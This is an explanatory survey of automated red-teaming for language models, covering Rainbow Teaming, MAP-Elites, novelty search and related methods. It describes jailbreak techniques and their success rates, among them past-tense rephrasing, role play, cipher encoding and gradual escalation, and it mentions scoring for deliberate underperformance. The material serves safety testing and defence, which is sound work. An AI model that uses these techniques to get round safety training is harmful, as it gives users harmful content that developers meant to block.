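# Automated red-teaming that searches for diverse and novel AI failures

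## Why testers automate the search for failures, and what counts as a new one

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail in order to learn how it fails. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces it to the 1960s, when the US military ran Cold War simulations to anticipate threats from the Soviet Union. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, accept any text and can answer with any text, so nobody can list in advance all the ways they might go wrong. Their developers took up red-teaming for this reason. Testers write inputs for the model being tested, called the target model, and check its responses for insults, leaked private data, instructions for violence and other failures. A judge, which may be a person, a classifier or another language model, decides whether each response counts as a failure. The attack success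 rate is the share of inputs whose responses the judge counts as failures.

In automated red-teaming, a program writes the test inputs, usually a second language model called the attacker model. The simplest versions search only for inputs that make the tested model fail. Others also reward inputs that differ from those already found, to try to find failures that no tester had in mind. Whether they succeed depends on what counts as a new failure.

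### What people find and what they miss

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), by Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, describes an early exercise with human testers. The researchers hired 324 US crowdworkers and told them to make an AI assistant behave badly, giving them a short list of example topics but otherwise leaving them free. At each turn, workers picked the more harmful of two candidate replies, and at the end they rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. The exercise produced 38,961 attacks. Most workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations, which implies total wages of very roughly $60,000 to $75,000. An AI company can afford that once, but it has to test every new model again, and it needs experts to write and judge attacks involving chemistry or weapons.

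The headcount also overstates how many people contributed substantially, since about 50 people produced roughly 80% of the attacks. Some workers used templates, such as asking for an insulting term for group X that begins with letter Y, then varying X and Y. This was a sensible approach for workers paid by the task.

The attacks nobody tried are more worrying. The target models had learned partly from Python code, yet Ganguli and colleagues saw no attack that asked for malicious code. Anthropic staff, testing informally, got harmful output by asking a model to play a malevolent character, an attack type missing from the crowdworkers' data. People try the attacks they have already thought of, and *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes that most testing is in English.

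People can still find failures that automated search misses. For *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues ran an online competition in which more than 500 participants attacked published defences. The participants collectively broke every scenario in a selected subset, while an automated search broke 69% of them. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) analysed attempts at security challenges and found a higher success rate for users who automated (69.5%) than for those who worked by hand (47.6%). But only 3 to 5% of users automated anything, and they may have been more skilled. The safer argument for automation is that it is easy to repeat and can run at a scale no group of people could match.

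### One language model writes tests for another

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes an automated method developed at the AI company DeepMind. An attacker model writes a question, a target chatbot answers it, and a classifier judges whether the answer is offensive. The chatbot was built on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. The attacker was also Gopher, and the classifier was a smaller version of Gopher trained on adversarial conversations written by people.

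The researchers tried four ways of generating questions. The simplest gave the attacker only the heading of a list of questions to ask someone, and the attacker continued the list. Of the half a million questions generated this way, 18,444 (3.7%) drew offensive replies. The second method added five earlier questions to the prompt as examples, favouring those that had drawn offensive replies, which raised the success rate with little loss of variety. Fine-tuning the attacker on its own successful questions worked about as well but produced less variety. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts the attacker's weights to increase the judge's score, was far more effective. At one setting, over 40% of questions drew an offensive reply, but 78% of all questions at that setting contained the word "invisible", because asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible tended to work.

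Perez and colleagues measured diversity by how many word sequences the questions shared. No method was best on both success and diversity, but a milder form of reinforcement learning matched human-written questions on both. Of the 100 phrases most associated with offensive replies, 37 never appeared in the human-written conversations. This shows that the words and topics differed, but not necessarily the causes of the failures.

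The same setup found 1,709 replies that repeated training data, and 3,206 replies (out of 100,000) that contained phone numbers. In each case, a person had first chosen the harm to look for and supplied a way to detect it. Perez and colleagues acknowledged that this limits the method, since a judge for hate speech will not detect misinformation.

Later work addressed the trade-off between success and diversity. *DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) credits the 2022 paper with starting the reinforcement-learning line of research, but criticizes it because its attackers end up almost deterministic.

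### Why an attacker repeats itself

Mode collapse, the narrowing of a generator's output to a few repeated patterns, can happen when an attacker learns from success alone. Suppose an attacker can ask three kinds of question, A, B and C, and the target fails on 40%, 30% and 20% of them respectively. If the attacker asks them in proportions *a*, *b* and *c*, its expected success rate is 0.4*a* + 0.3*b* + 0.2*c*, which is highest when *a* = 1, so it will learn to ask only A. Out of 1,000 questions it would get 400 failures, all alike. An even split would get 300, spread over three problems that each need fixing. The developer would learn more from the even split, even though its attack success rate is lower.

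Perez and colleagues limited this by penalizing the attacker for drifting from its starting output distribution, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the attacker in the example starts by asking the three questions equally often and the penalty has weight β, its best strategy is to ask each question in proportion to e^(r/β), where r is that question's success rate. With β = 0.1, it asks A 67% of the time, B 24% and C 9%. With β = 0.02, it asks A more than 99% of the time.

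The penalty only preserves variety that the original model already had. If that model almost never generates a certain kind of question, the penalty doesn't push the attacker to generate it more often. One later approach to this problem is to add novelty rewards, which score an input higher the less it resembles earlier ones.

### The loop that the methods share

Nasr and colleagues fit gradient-based attacks, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search and human red-teaming into a single loop. For judging novelty it helps to separate five parts of it:

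1. People supply seeds: examples, categories or instructions that start the search.
2. Something varies them, whether a crowdworker, a language model that rewrites prompts, or an update to the attacker's weights.
3. The target model responds.
4. The judge gives a verdict.
5. A rule decides what to keep and build on.

Methods that seek diversity differ most visibly from other methods in the rule they use in step 5. Rainbow Teaming, for example, keeps the best attack it has found for each combination of topic and attack style.

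*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows how much such a rule can matter. The system it describes takes seeds from vulnerability databases and published research, mutates them, and scores the responses of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B in six categories, including data theft and deliberate underperformance. It keeps prompts that raise the score or add something different. The full system found 47 vulnerabilities, 12 of which the researchers call previously undocumented. Without the diversity requirement, the total fell only to 39, but the number of undocumented vulnerabilities halved to 6 and the search reached four categories instead of six.

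The diversity rule was therefore worth including, but all 12 undocumented patterns fall within categories that the designers had chosen beforehand, and people shape every such loop through their choice of seeds and judge. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 190 of them automated, and then ran 22,500 simulated attacks while varying only the instructions and the target. Changing the kind of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, compared with 1.31 for changing the target model. They conclude that designers decide which risks an exercise covers, rather than discovering them. The simulations support a narrower claim, since every instruction named a harm and the experiment could not count unnamed harms. The broader conclusion still follows reasonably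 well from how the loop works, because a failure that the judge has no criterion for does not appear in the results.

### Three grades of novelty

A search can produce something new in a weak sense without telling a developer anything useful. The weakest kind of novelty is a new wording of a known attack. The crowdworkers' insult template gives one for every new pair of X and Y. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) produce rewordings on purpose. They show a language model one jailbreak (an input that gets a model to provide what it was trained to refuse) and ask for others in the same style aimed at different harmful requests.

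The next level of novelty is a new combination of known elements. For example, one known attack leads a conversation towards a forbidden topic in small steps, and another writes requests in a simple code. Peng and colleagues built a variant that escalates gradually and encodes every message. A filter exposed only to the unencoded version might miss this combination.

The strongest grade of novelty is a new failure class, a group of failures with a common cause, so that a fix trained on some members should work on the rest. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) gives an example that looks like mere rewording. A language model rephrased 100 harmful requests as questions about how people did such things in the past. OpenAI's GPT-4o complied with 1% of the direct requests, but with 57% of the rephrased ones at the first attempt and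 88% within twenty attempts. How different two prompts look is evidently a poor guide to whether they exploit different weaknesses.

### A test for a new failure class

The definition suggests a better way to tell whether newly found failures are of a new kind, which is to test them against a fix trained only on known failures. If the fix stops them, they belong with the old failures, however odd they look. If they get through, testers can train another fix on a few of them and check whether it stops the others. If it does, they share a separate cause.

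Past-tense requests meet both conditions. Neither ordinary refusal training nor training against machine-optimized attack strings stopped them. On R2D2, a model with the second kind of training, putting requests in the past tense raised the attack success rate from 23% to 98%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse 394 past-tense versions of 50 requests and tested it on 50 different requests. The success rate fell from 74% to 24% when refusals made up 2% of the training data, and to 0% when they made up 5%. Refusals of borderline but harmless requests rose from 3% to 6% at the 2% level and to 22% at the 5% level. The test has to count these unnecessary refusals, because a model that refuses everything would put all failures into one class. *PAST2HARM* (2026), which extends the attack to multimodal models, explains the vulnerability by assuming that safety training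 consists mostly of present-tense commands.

Combinations of known elements are weaker candidates for a new class. Peng and colleagues gave an input filter one example of each of six attack strategies, plus machine-written imitations. Attack success then fell by an average of 99.6% on the same strategies and 93.6% on variants the filter had not seen, so most of the variants were effectively not new. But filters that match fixed text patterns lost much more of their effectiveness on those variants, so whether a variant counts as new depends partly on which fix one uses.

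Some defences stop nearly all the attacks they are tested on, including kinds they were not trained on. The defence in *AttentionSwitch* (2026), which adjusts selected components inside the model, rejected 96.4% of attacks after training only on plain harmful requests. Adding human-written jailbreaks and machine-optimized strings to its training made little difference. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) uses a formal version of this test for attacks that extract a model's hidden instructions. It trains a detector on every attack family except one, then tests it on the family left out. The detector caught 99.98% of the unseen attacks on average. Taken at face value, these results would mean that hardly any distinct failure classes are left to find.

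Nasr and colleagues tuned attacks against 12 published defences and achieved success rates above 90% on most of them, including 96% on one that had reported a 2% rate against a fixed set of attacks. Each success probably doesn't count as a new class of failure. For defences that work by adding instructions to the prompt, the same types of attack succeeded with the defence as without it, because the defence had blocked particular strings without fixing the underlying weakness.

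The fix used in the test must therefore stop fresh examples of the failures it was trained on. Otherwise, an attack that gets past it does not show a new kind of failure. The new failures should also come from a search that was not tuned against that fix, since enough tuning may get an old kind of attack through. Even then, the result depends on which fixes were tried, so it is worth trying more than one.

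Annotators' novelty scores, the basis for Wei and colleagues' 12 undocumented patterns, cannot settle the question in the same way. Every method of diverse search, including archives and novelty rewards, should be judged by the grade of novelty it reaches: new wordings, new combinations, or failures that existing fixes do not address.

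## Archives that keep one best attack of each kind

Rainbow Teaming's rule of keeping the best attack for each combination of topic and style comes from evolutionary computation, where programs improve solutions by making slightly changed copies and selecting among them. Researchers in that field had long seen searches settle on one good solution and stop improving, much as an attacker trained only on success settles on one question. Archive methods grew partly out of an experiment that did not reward success.

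### Novelty search

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. If the maze has dead ends near the exit, scoring each network by the obvious measure, how close its robot ends up to the exit, favors robots that drive into them. Robots that start on the real route, which first leads away from the exit, score badly and drop out of the search.

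Novelty search replaces this score with one for behaving differently. In the maze, a robot's behaviour is simply the point where it stops, and its score is the average distance to its *k* nearest neighbours:

ρ(x) = (1/*k*) × [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

The neighbours μ₁ to μₖ come from the current population and from a permanent archive, which admits any robot whose score exceeds a threshold. With *k* = 2, a robot that stops 1 and 3 units from its nearest neighbours scores 2, while one that stops 10 and 14 units away scores 12, wherever the exit is. The highest-scoring robots reproduce. Once many robots have stopped in a dead end, another that stops there gets a low score, so selection favours robots that stop elsewhere.

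On the harder of two mazes, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs, compared with 3 when robots were scored by distance to the exit and 4 when they were selected at random. But when Lehman and Stanley removed two of the outer walls, so that robots could wander off into empty space, novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs. Prompts are more like the open maze, since there are endless ways to write a harmless question that resembles no earlier one. A red-teaming search therefore needs to reward successful attacks as well as novelty.

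Lehman and Stanley also tried describing behaviour more coarsely, by the grid square in which a robot stopped. Even a 2×2 grid solved the hard maze consistently, though the worst grid, 4×4, took about three times as many trials as exact positions. Describing behaviour by distance to the exit solved the maze in only 11 of 40 runs, because it groups together robots in different parts of the maze. So the categories can be crude, as long as they don't merge intermediate steps that the search needs to keep separate.

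### MAP-Elites, step by step

Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, put performance back in. Their algorithm, MAP-Elites, is the basis of most quality-diversity search in red-teaming, meaning search for a collection of solutions that are each effective and differ from one another. The user chooses a measure of performance and a few descriptors, which are the features by which solutions should differ, and divides each descriptor into bins. The bins form a grid. In one of Mouret and Clune's examples, the aim is to find the fastest robot for every combination of height and weight. The algorithm then runs as follows:

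1. Generate some random solutions and put each in the cell that matches its descriptors, keeping only the best in each cell.
2. Pick an occupied cell at random and make an altered copy of its solution.
3. Measure the copy's performance and descriptors.
4. If the copy's cell is empty or holds a worse solution, store the copy there. Otherwise discard it.
5. Go back to step 2.

This invented example has two topics and two attack styles. Performance is the judge's estimated probability, from 0 to 1, that the target's response is harmful. The last four columns show the best score in each cell after each update.

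| Update | Parent's cell | New prompt's cell and score | Fraud, role play | Fraud, misspelling | Violence, role play | Violence, misspelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 0.3 | empty | 0.6 | empty |
| 1 | Fraud, role play | Fraud, misspelling: 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | empty |
| 2 | Violence, role play | Violence, role play: 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | empty |
| 3 | Fraud, misspelling | Violence, misspelling: 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
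| 4 | Violence, misspelling | Fraud, misspelling: 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

Update 1 stores a low-scoring prompt because its cell was empty. Update 2 discards a prompt that scores higher than two of the stored ones, because the search compares it only with the prompt already in its cell. In update 3, the lowest-scoring prompt in the grid becomes the parent of the highest-scoring one. A search that kept only high-scoring prompts would have discarded that parent. Researchers call such intermediate solutions stepping stones.

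Mouret and Clune found evidence that stepping stones matter. They evolved neural networks for a pattern-recognition task and sorted them into a grid by wiring cost and modularity. MAP-Elites filled more cells than an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, random sampling or a version of novelty search that also rewards performance. It also found the best single network. Successful networks had often descended from networks in distant parts of the grid. These results were preliminary, and Mouret and Clune planned to redo them.

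They also warned that a cell can stay empty because no solution of that kind exists or because the search failed to find it. The same is true of attacks, so an empty or low-scoring cell is weak evidence that the target model is safe against that kind.

### How Rainbow Teaming adapts the grid

*Rainbow Teaming* (2024), by Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues at Meta, University College London and the University of Oxford, brought MAP-Elites to attacks on language models. Its main grid crosses ten risk categories, including fraud, self-harm and terrorism, with ten attack styles, including role play, slang, misspellings and false claims of authority. Each of the 100 cells holds one prompt. One iteration works like this:

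1. The program picks a stored prompt at random as the parent. It also picks the cell that the new prompt should fill, favouring cells whose current prompts score low.
2. A mutator, here the language model Llama 2 70B, rewrites the parent twice, first to fit the chosen risk category and then to fit the chosen style.
3. A filter discards the new prompt if it overlaps too much with its parent, as measured by BLEU, a score based on shared word sequences.
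4. The target model responds to the new prompt.
5. A judge, also Llama 2 70B, compares this response with the response to the prompt already in the cell. The program keeps the prompt that drew the more harmful response.

Standard MAP-Elites creates a solution, then measures which cell it belongs in. Rainbow Teaming instead chooses the cell first, prompts the mutator to write for it, and files the result there without checking that it fits. Samvelyan and colleagues did this to avoid classifier errors and because they expected an undirected mutator to neglect whole categories. The drawback is that a prompt may not match its cell's label, so one filed under slang might contain hardly any slang.

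The pairwise judge is the other main change. Samvelyan and colleagues compared it with a version that used the score from Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier. The scored version did better according to Llama Guard but worse according to GPT-4, which suggests that it exploited the classifier. It also soon reached the maximum score in many cells and could no longer detect improvements there, whereas a pairwise judge can still rank one successful attack above another.

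### What the archives contained

After 2,000 iterations, about 92% of the prompts in the archives succeeded against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% succeeded against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, with GPT-4 judging what counted as harmful. These rates cover only the prompts that remained in the archives. Each iteration processed a batch of at least 16 prompts, so a run generated at least 32,000 candidates to fill 100 cells.

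The search could also choose the easiest request within each category. When Samvelyan and colleagues aimed it at 100 specific harmful behaviours from the benchmark JailbreakBench, only 8 of 1,000 prompts succeeded according to the benchmark's classifier, or 66 according to Llama Guard. PAIR, a method in which an attacker model repeatedly revises a request for one given harm, did worse. With the same mutator model, 1 of its 2,000 prompts succeeded according to the benchmark's classifier, or 14 according to Llama Guard.

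Two baselines tested whether reusing earlier attacks helped. One ignored the archive and wrote every prompt from scratch. The other reused stored prompts only within their own cells, so a fraud prompt could never become the parent of a violence prompt. Both had lower success rates than the full method. A separate experiment made the first comparison on trivia questions, searching for ones that a small model answered worse than a larger one and sorting them by topic, question word and length. With reuse, the search filled 97% of cells and reached an average fitness of 0.91. Without reuse, it still filled 90% and reached 0.79, but the questions overlapped more.

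We learn more about diversity from the test of the similarity filter, which removed about 24% of new prompts. Without it, the success rate rose from 0.92 to 0.99, but self-BLEU, a measure of how much the prompts in an archive overlap, rose from 0.42 to 0.79. The search had found a few very effective prompts and placed near-copies of them in many cells, which it could do because the categories overlap. An archive can therefore have all 100 cells full and contain only a handful of ideas. Samvelyan and colleagues point out that such copies can help find a weakness that cuts across categories, but the developer then has only one problem to fix.

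Attacks found on one model often worked on others, keeping on average about half of their original success rate. The results depended heavily on the direction of transfer. Prompts found against Llama 3 succeeded 82% of the time on Mistral and 66% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Prompts found against Mistral succeeded only 10% of the time on Llama 3 and 1% on Llama 2, so an archive built against an easy target is little help in assessing a harder one.

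### What the fine-tuning experiment implies

Samvelyan and colleagues then used the attacks to train Llama 2-chat 7B to refuse them. They generated 15 archives, 1,500 prompts in all, and fine-tuned the model on 12 of them. On the other three, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 0.3% as judged by GPT-4, and from 95% to 0.7% as judged by Llama Guard. PAIR's success rate fell from 14% to 0%. Scores for mathematics, general knowledge and helpfulness barely changed, but none of these directly measures refusals of harmless requests.

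A fix trained on 12 archives also covered the three held-out ones, so the held-out archives contained almost nothing new by the test for a new failure class. This isn't very surprising, since all 15 runs used the same categories, mutator and target. Repeating the same search yielded more examples of failures that the first runs had already exposed.

When Samvelyan and colleagues ran a fresh search against the repaired model, 39% of the prompts in the final archive succeeded. Repeated attempts could produce a rate that high even if the search found no new kinds of failure. Suppose the repaired model still fails on one candidate in 500, at random. A fixed test of 300 prompts would probably find one failure or none. A search that tries 240 candidates for each cell would find at least one failure in about 38% of cells (1 − 0.998²⁴⁰), even if it learned nothing from earlier attempts. The real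 search does learn from them, so it could reach the same percentage with a lower underlying failure rate.

The experiment therefore shows that a model can resist most attacks in a fixed set and still fail many times when a new search is run against it. The second search optimized its attacks against the fix it was testing, so the experiment doesn't establish whether those failures have a new cause. Samvelyan and colleagues expected further rounds of search and training to make the model even more robust.

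### Successors that store more or measure more

Later versions changed what a cell holds and how a prompt gets into it. *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) lets each cell hold any number of prompts, provided that a judge puts the probability of a harmful response above 0.6. Against Ministral 8B, its search collected 10,418 unique prompts, compared with 100 for Rainbow Teaming, with similar textual diversity. The increase is largely due to the storage rule, since Rainbow Teaming's grid could hold at most 100 prompts.

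The success rates are harder to interpret. With one prompt per cell and seeds from the same dataset, RainbowPlus reached 95.55% on Ministral 8B, one of four target models, compared with 54.36% for Rainbow Teaming. On Gemma 2 9B, with different seeds, the rates were 89.04% and 2.84%. But Dang and colleagues replaced the pairwise judge with the kind of absolute score that Samvelyan and colleagues had found easy to exploit. They guided the search with one version of Llama Guard 3 and measured success with a larger version. If both versions make the same mistakes, some of the gain may come from attacks that the judge wrongly counts as successes.

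Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, went further by using the grid to train attacker models. Their grid has 154 cells, combining 14 risk categories with 11 attack styles. Ten of the styles come from Rainbow Teaming, and the other is for plain requests. Four attackers, each built on the small language model GPT-2, specialize in different styles. In training, the program asks an attacker for a particular category and style. The reward is the product of three probabilities estimated by judges: that the response is harmful, that the response belongs to the requested category, and that the prompt has the requested style. A prompt with values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 gets a reward of 0.36. An attacker that ignores the requested style therefore loses most of its reward even if the attack succeeds.

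The attackers train on new attempts and on the archive, which keeps several of the most harmful prompts for each cell. Unlike Rainbow Teaming, the program files each prompt by the category and style that the judges assign to it.

The table lists two measures that Wang and colleagues report, the QD-Score first and coverage second. The QD-Score is the sum of the harm scores of the best prompt in each cell, so its maximum here is 154. Coverage is the share of cells that contain any prompt, successful or not. Ruby Teaming is a 2024 variant of Rainbow Teaming that adds a memory of earlier attacks. GFlowNets is a way of training an attacker to sample prompts in proportion to their reward.

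| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 32.1; 40% | 53.2; 66% | 60.0; 46% |
| Ruby Teaming | 45.5; 58% | 74.8; 82% | 64.6; 54% |
| GFlowNets | 80.2; 74% | 77.0; 75% | 101.3; 80% |
| Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming | 102.2; 96% | 93.9; 98% | 130.2; 98% |

When judges sorted Rainbow Teaming's prompts by what they actually contained, about half the cells were empty, even though the method gives the mutator a target cell and so should be able to fill nearly all of them. At least part of the shortfall probably comes from prompts that did not match their labels.

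The new method had one advantage over Rainbow Teaming and Ruby Teaming in this comparison: its trained attackers first learned from a set of prompts that Wang and colleagues had improved with PAIR, while the other two methods started from raw benchmark prompts. On Llama 3.1, this preliminary training alone, with the category and style given in the instruction, produced a QD-Score of 64.0 and 75% coverage, ahead of both earlier methods. The comparison with GFlowNets is fairer because that attacker had the same starting data.

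An attacker rewarded for satisfying a style judge might also learn that judge's quirks. Wang and colleagues checked this by having a different model, Qwen3.6, relabel the styles. The QD-Scores fell only to 96.2, 91.9 and 117.4, still well above those of the alternatives. The prompts found against Gemma 2 9B also transferred to larger models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-Chat, better than those of the other methods tested. The attackers became much better at filling the grid, but people had written all 25 of its labels, and any search over chosen axes is limited in the same way.

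### Evolving recipes, and doing without a grid

In *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety*, Mitra (2026) evolves recipes for attacks. A recipe specifies a main strategy, such as role play or a hypothetical scenario, an optional second strategy, a persona, and an encoding, such as a simple letter-substitution cipher. A program then uses templates to turn the recipe into a prompt. This makes the results easy to read. For example, a developer can see at once that a model resists hypothetical scenarios in plain text but not in cipher.

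The grid has six strategies, six encodings and six ranges of prompt length, or 216 cells. The search filled 36 of them and filled no new ones after about generation 20 of 30. With only 36 possible pairs of strategy and encoding, it had little left to discover. It can only recombine known elements, so it cannot invent a new strategy.

Mitra attacked four models. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash each reached a top score of 0.8, on different combinations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never exceeded 0.4, the score for an ambiguous response, and Devstral-small-2, a coding model without dedicated safety training, reached 1.0 with every strategy. These were not the leading models of 2026, and the scores are rough because the judge mainly checked for stock refusal phrases and misclassified about 12% of 50 sampled responses. Every attack also carried the same vague placeholder request, so a model could score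 high by complying without giving dangerous help. The search couldn't build on Claude's ambiguous responses, because no change looks like an improvement when every cell scores 0.4.

One way to avoid fixed labels is to let groups form during the search. Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, sorted prompts into "species" by similarity of meaning and chose parents partly by species. They tested two measures of similarity and two ways of forming groups, with ten runs of 2,000 evaluations for each of the four combinations. In all four, the highest-scoring prompts became less diverse over time, and keeping more species did not reliably keep them more diverse.

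The similarity measure had a large effect on the groups. One measure compared numerical representations of the prompts' meaning, and the second used a language model to judge whether two prompts implied each other. When Shelar and Desell let groups grow by chains of similar prompts, the first measure kept successful prompts spread across the original topics. The second produced a few large groups of mixed topics, and most of its high-scoring prompts were variants of a few seeds, but its best scores were just as high. With the labels removed, the designer no longer had to choose categories but still had to choose how to define similarity.

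## How the choice of categories limits what an archive can find

A Rainbow Teaming archive has 100 cells, one for each combination of ten risk categories and ten attack styles, so it can report at most 100 kinds of attack, however long the search runs. It can identify even fewer separate weaknesses, because a single weakness, such as vulnerability to slang in every risk category, can fill ten cells.

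The categories missing from a list matter more than the number on it. The ten risk categories in *Rainbow Teaming* leave out defamation, invasion of privacy and false information about elections, all of which are among the 14 that Wang and colleagues used. The instructions for GPT-4, which counted the successful attacks, list only the same ten topics, so a prompt that drew a false claim about how to vote would probably count as a failed attack.

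Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that later systems could discover the categories automatically. Adding categories by hand takes work because the mutator needs specially written examples for each style. Dang and colleagues let each cell hold more prompts but also fixed the categories beforehand.

### Where an unlisted attack ends up

Past-tense requests turned out to be their own class of failure, but none of Rainbow Teaming's ten styles concerns tense. Suppose the program asks for a fraud prompt in slang, and the mutator writes a question about how people used to commit fraud, with a slang word or two. The target model answers it. The judge compares only the responses and finds the new one more harmful, so the program stores the prompt under fraud and slang. Anyone reading the grid will conclude that the model is vulnerable to slang.

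The mistake can then spread. The stored prompt may become the parent of prompts for other cells, and the mutator may keep the past tense because its instructions mention only topic and style. Past-tense questions could end up in dozens of cells under all ten style labels, and the developer would count one weakness as ten. The archive could also lose the attack. If the only copy is in the slang cell, any slang prompt that draws a more harmful response will replace it.

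Wrong labels make it harder to diagnose failures than to fix them. If the developer fine-tunes the model to refuse everything in the archive, the training data will include the past-tense questions, and the model may learn to refuse them even though nobody noticed what they had in common.

### Measuring where an attack belongs

An archive can avoid misfiling by measuring each attack before storing it, as Wang and colleagues do. This would probably move the past-tense question out of the slang cell. But the style judge has to pick one of 11 styles, with no "none of these" option, and would probably pick "historical scenario" because its instructions illustrate that style with a question about a crime committed a year earlier. A developer might then train the model on stories set in past centuries and miss the real cause.

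Measured labels can also steer an attacker away from styles that are not on the list. Wang and colleagues' reward is a product that includes the probability of the requested style. Suppose a question in the past tense, an unlisted style, gets 0.9 for harm and 0.9 for category, but only 0.3 for style. Its reward is 0.243. An ordinary slang prompt that gets 0.6 for harm, 0.9 for category and 0.9 for style has a reward of 0.486, twice as high, even though it is less likely to draw a harmful response. Wang and colleagues say their grid is only one possible choice and leave a systematic comparison with others to future work.

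In *Manifold of Failure*, Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) replaced named styles with two numerical scales. A language model scored each prompt from 0 to 1 for how indirect the request was and for how much authority the writer claimed. Each scale was divided into 25 bins, giving 625 cells. The search started from 100 seed prompts and ran for 15,000 iterations against each target. Two judges scored every response for ten kinds of harm, and the highest of the ten scores counted.

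| Target model | Cells filled | Cells scoring above 0.5 | Mean score of filled cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 394 | 370 | 0.93 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 227 | 146 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 452 | 0 | 0.47 |

GPT-5-Mini was clearly the most robust of the three models, but its mean of 0.47 doesn't imply that its responses were half harmful. Its highest score under every method, even random sampling, was exactly 0.50. The scoring rule appears to average the judges' safe-or-unsafe votes with their probabilities, so a response that both judges vote safe could not score above 0.5.

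On this map, a past-tense question would land near the corner for plain requests, since it is fairly direct and claims no authority. If it worked where plain requests failed, it would replace them in their cell, and the map would show the model failing on direct requests. The map also doesn't separate types of harm, so fraud prompts and violence prompts compete for the same cells.

Munshi and colleagues call connected regions of high-scoring cells "basins". Neighbouring cells share a level of directness and authority but not necessarily a cause, so a basin may not be a single class of failure. Their experiments with defences also show how hard the maps are to interpret. When a language model rewrote prompts before they reached Llama 3 8B, only 27% of the 370 failing cells still failed, but most of the others were now empty rather than safe. The archive had only about 117 filled cells, of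 which about 107 failed, so at most about ten of the original failing cells can have become safe.

They also offer a theoretical reason for basins to persist. If a defence leaves safe prompts unchanged and never treats similar prompts very differently, then:

harm after the defence ≥ 0.5 − *L* × *K* × (distance to the nearest safe prompt)

Here *L* limits how fast harm can change between nearby prompts, and *K* limits how much the defence can increase the distance between them. Munshi and colleagues found no violations of this bound, but their estimates of *L* and *K* make it very weak. For the rewriting defence, *L* is 6.75 and *K* is 13.14, so the right-hand side falls below zero at a distance of about 0.006. Harm scores are never negative, so any score satisfies the bound beyond that distance.

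### Learning the axes from data

Robotics researchers have tried to avoid choosing descriptors. *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation* (2021) tests AURORA, a method that derives them from a robot's raw sensor data. *Relevance-guided Unsupervised Discovery of Abilities with Quality-Diversity Algorithms* (2022) explains that AURORA alternates between ordinary search and training an encoder, a program that compresses the sensor data into a few numbers. Those numbers become the new descriptors, and AURORA recalculates them for every stored solution before it resumes the search. In *Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery* (2022), AURORA performed only slightly worse than MAP-Elites with predefined descriptors.

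*AutoQD* (Hedayatian and Nikolaidis, 2025) describes a controller's behaviour more fully, by how often it reaches each situation and what it does there. The method converts this description into a long list of numbers, ψ, so that controllers that behave differently have lists that are far apart. The descriptors are **A**ψ + **b**, where **A** and **b** come from a form of principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. Better-performing controllers count for more in this calculation, and the program repeats it as the archive grows.

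A method like this could find an axis that no designer had thought of, but it favours differences that are already common. If a fraction *p* of the stored attacks has some feature, the variance due to that feature is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). This product is 0.25 for a feature that half of the attacks share and 0.0099 for one that appears in one attack out of 100, so the common feature has about 25 times as much influence on the axes, other things being equal. A single past-tense question would hardly affect them. It would have to stay in the archive and produce many successful descendants before tense could become an axis.

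*Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses learned axes to test models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. The program keeps the instruction fixed and varies 25 numbers that describe a simulated scene, such as the positions of the objects, the camera and the light. People chose what to vary, but the archive's axes come from the model's internal activations at the start of each attempt. PCA reduces these activations to two numbers, which retain about half of the variance, and the archive divides them into a 100 × 100 grid. Two scenes therefore count as different if the model processes them differently. Zhao and colleagues calculate the axes once, from randomly varied scenes, so the axes can't adapt to what the search finds.

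A scene's score is the controller's failure rate over four attempts, or zero if all four fail. Zhao and colleagues wanted scenes in which the robot sometimes succeeds, because they later train the controller on those successes. This makes sense for repairing the controller, but it means the search does not reward the most consistent failures.

With 3,200 attempts each, the method found more varied scenes than random variation or a search for failures alone, as measured by a separate image model. This held for all three controllers tested. On π0.5, where failures of the right kind were hardest to find, the method also found more of them than either alternative.

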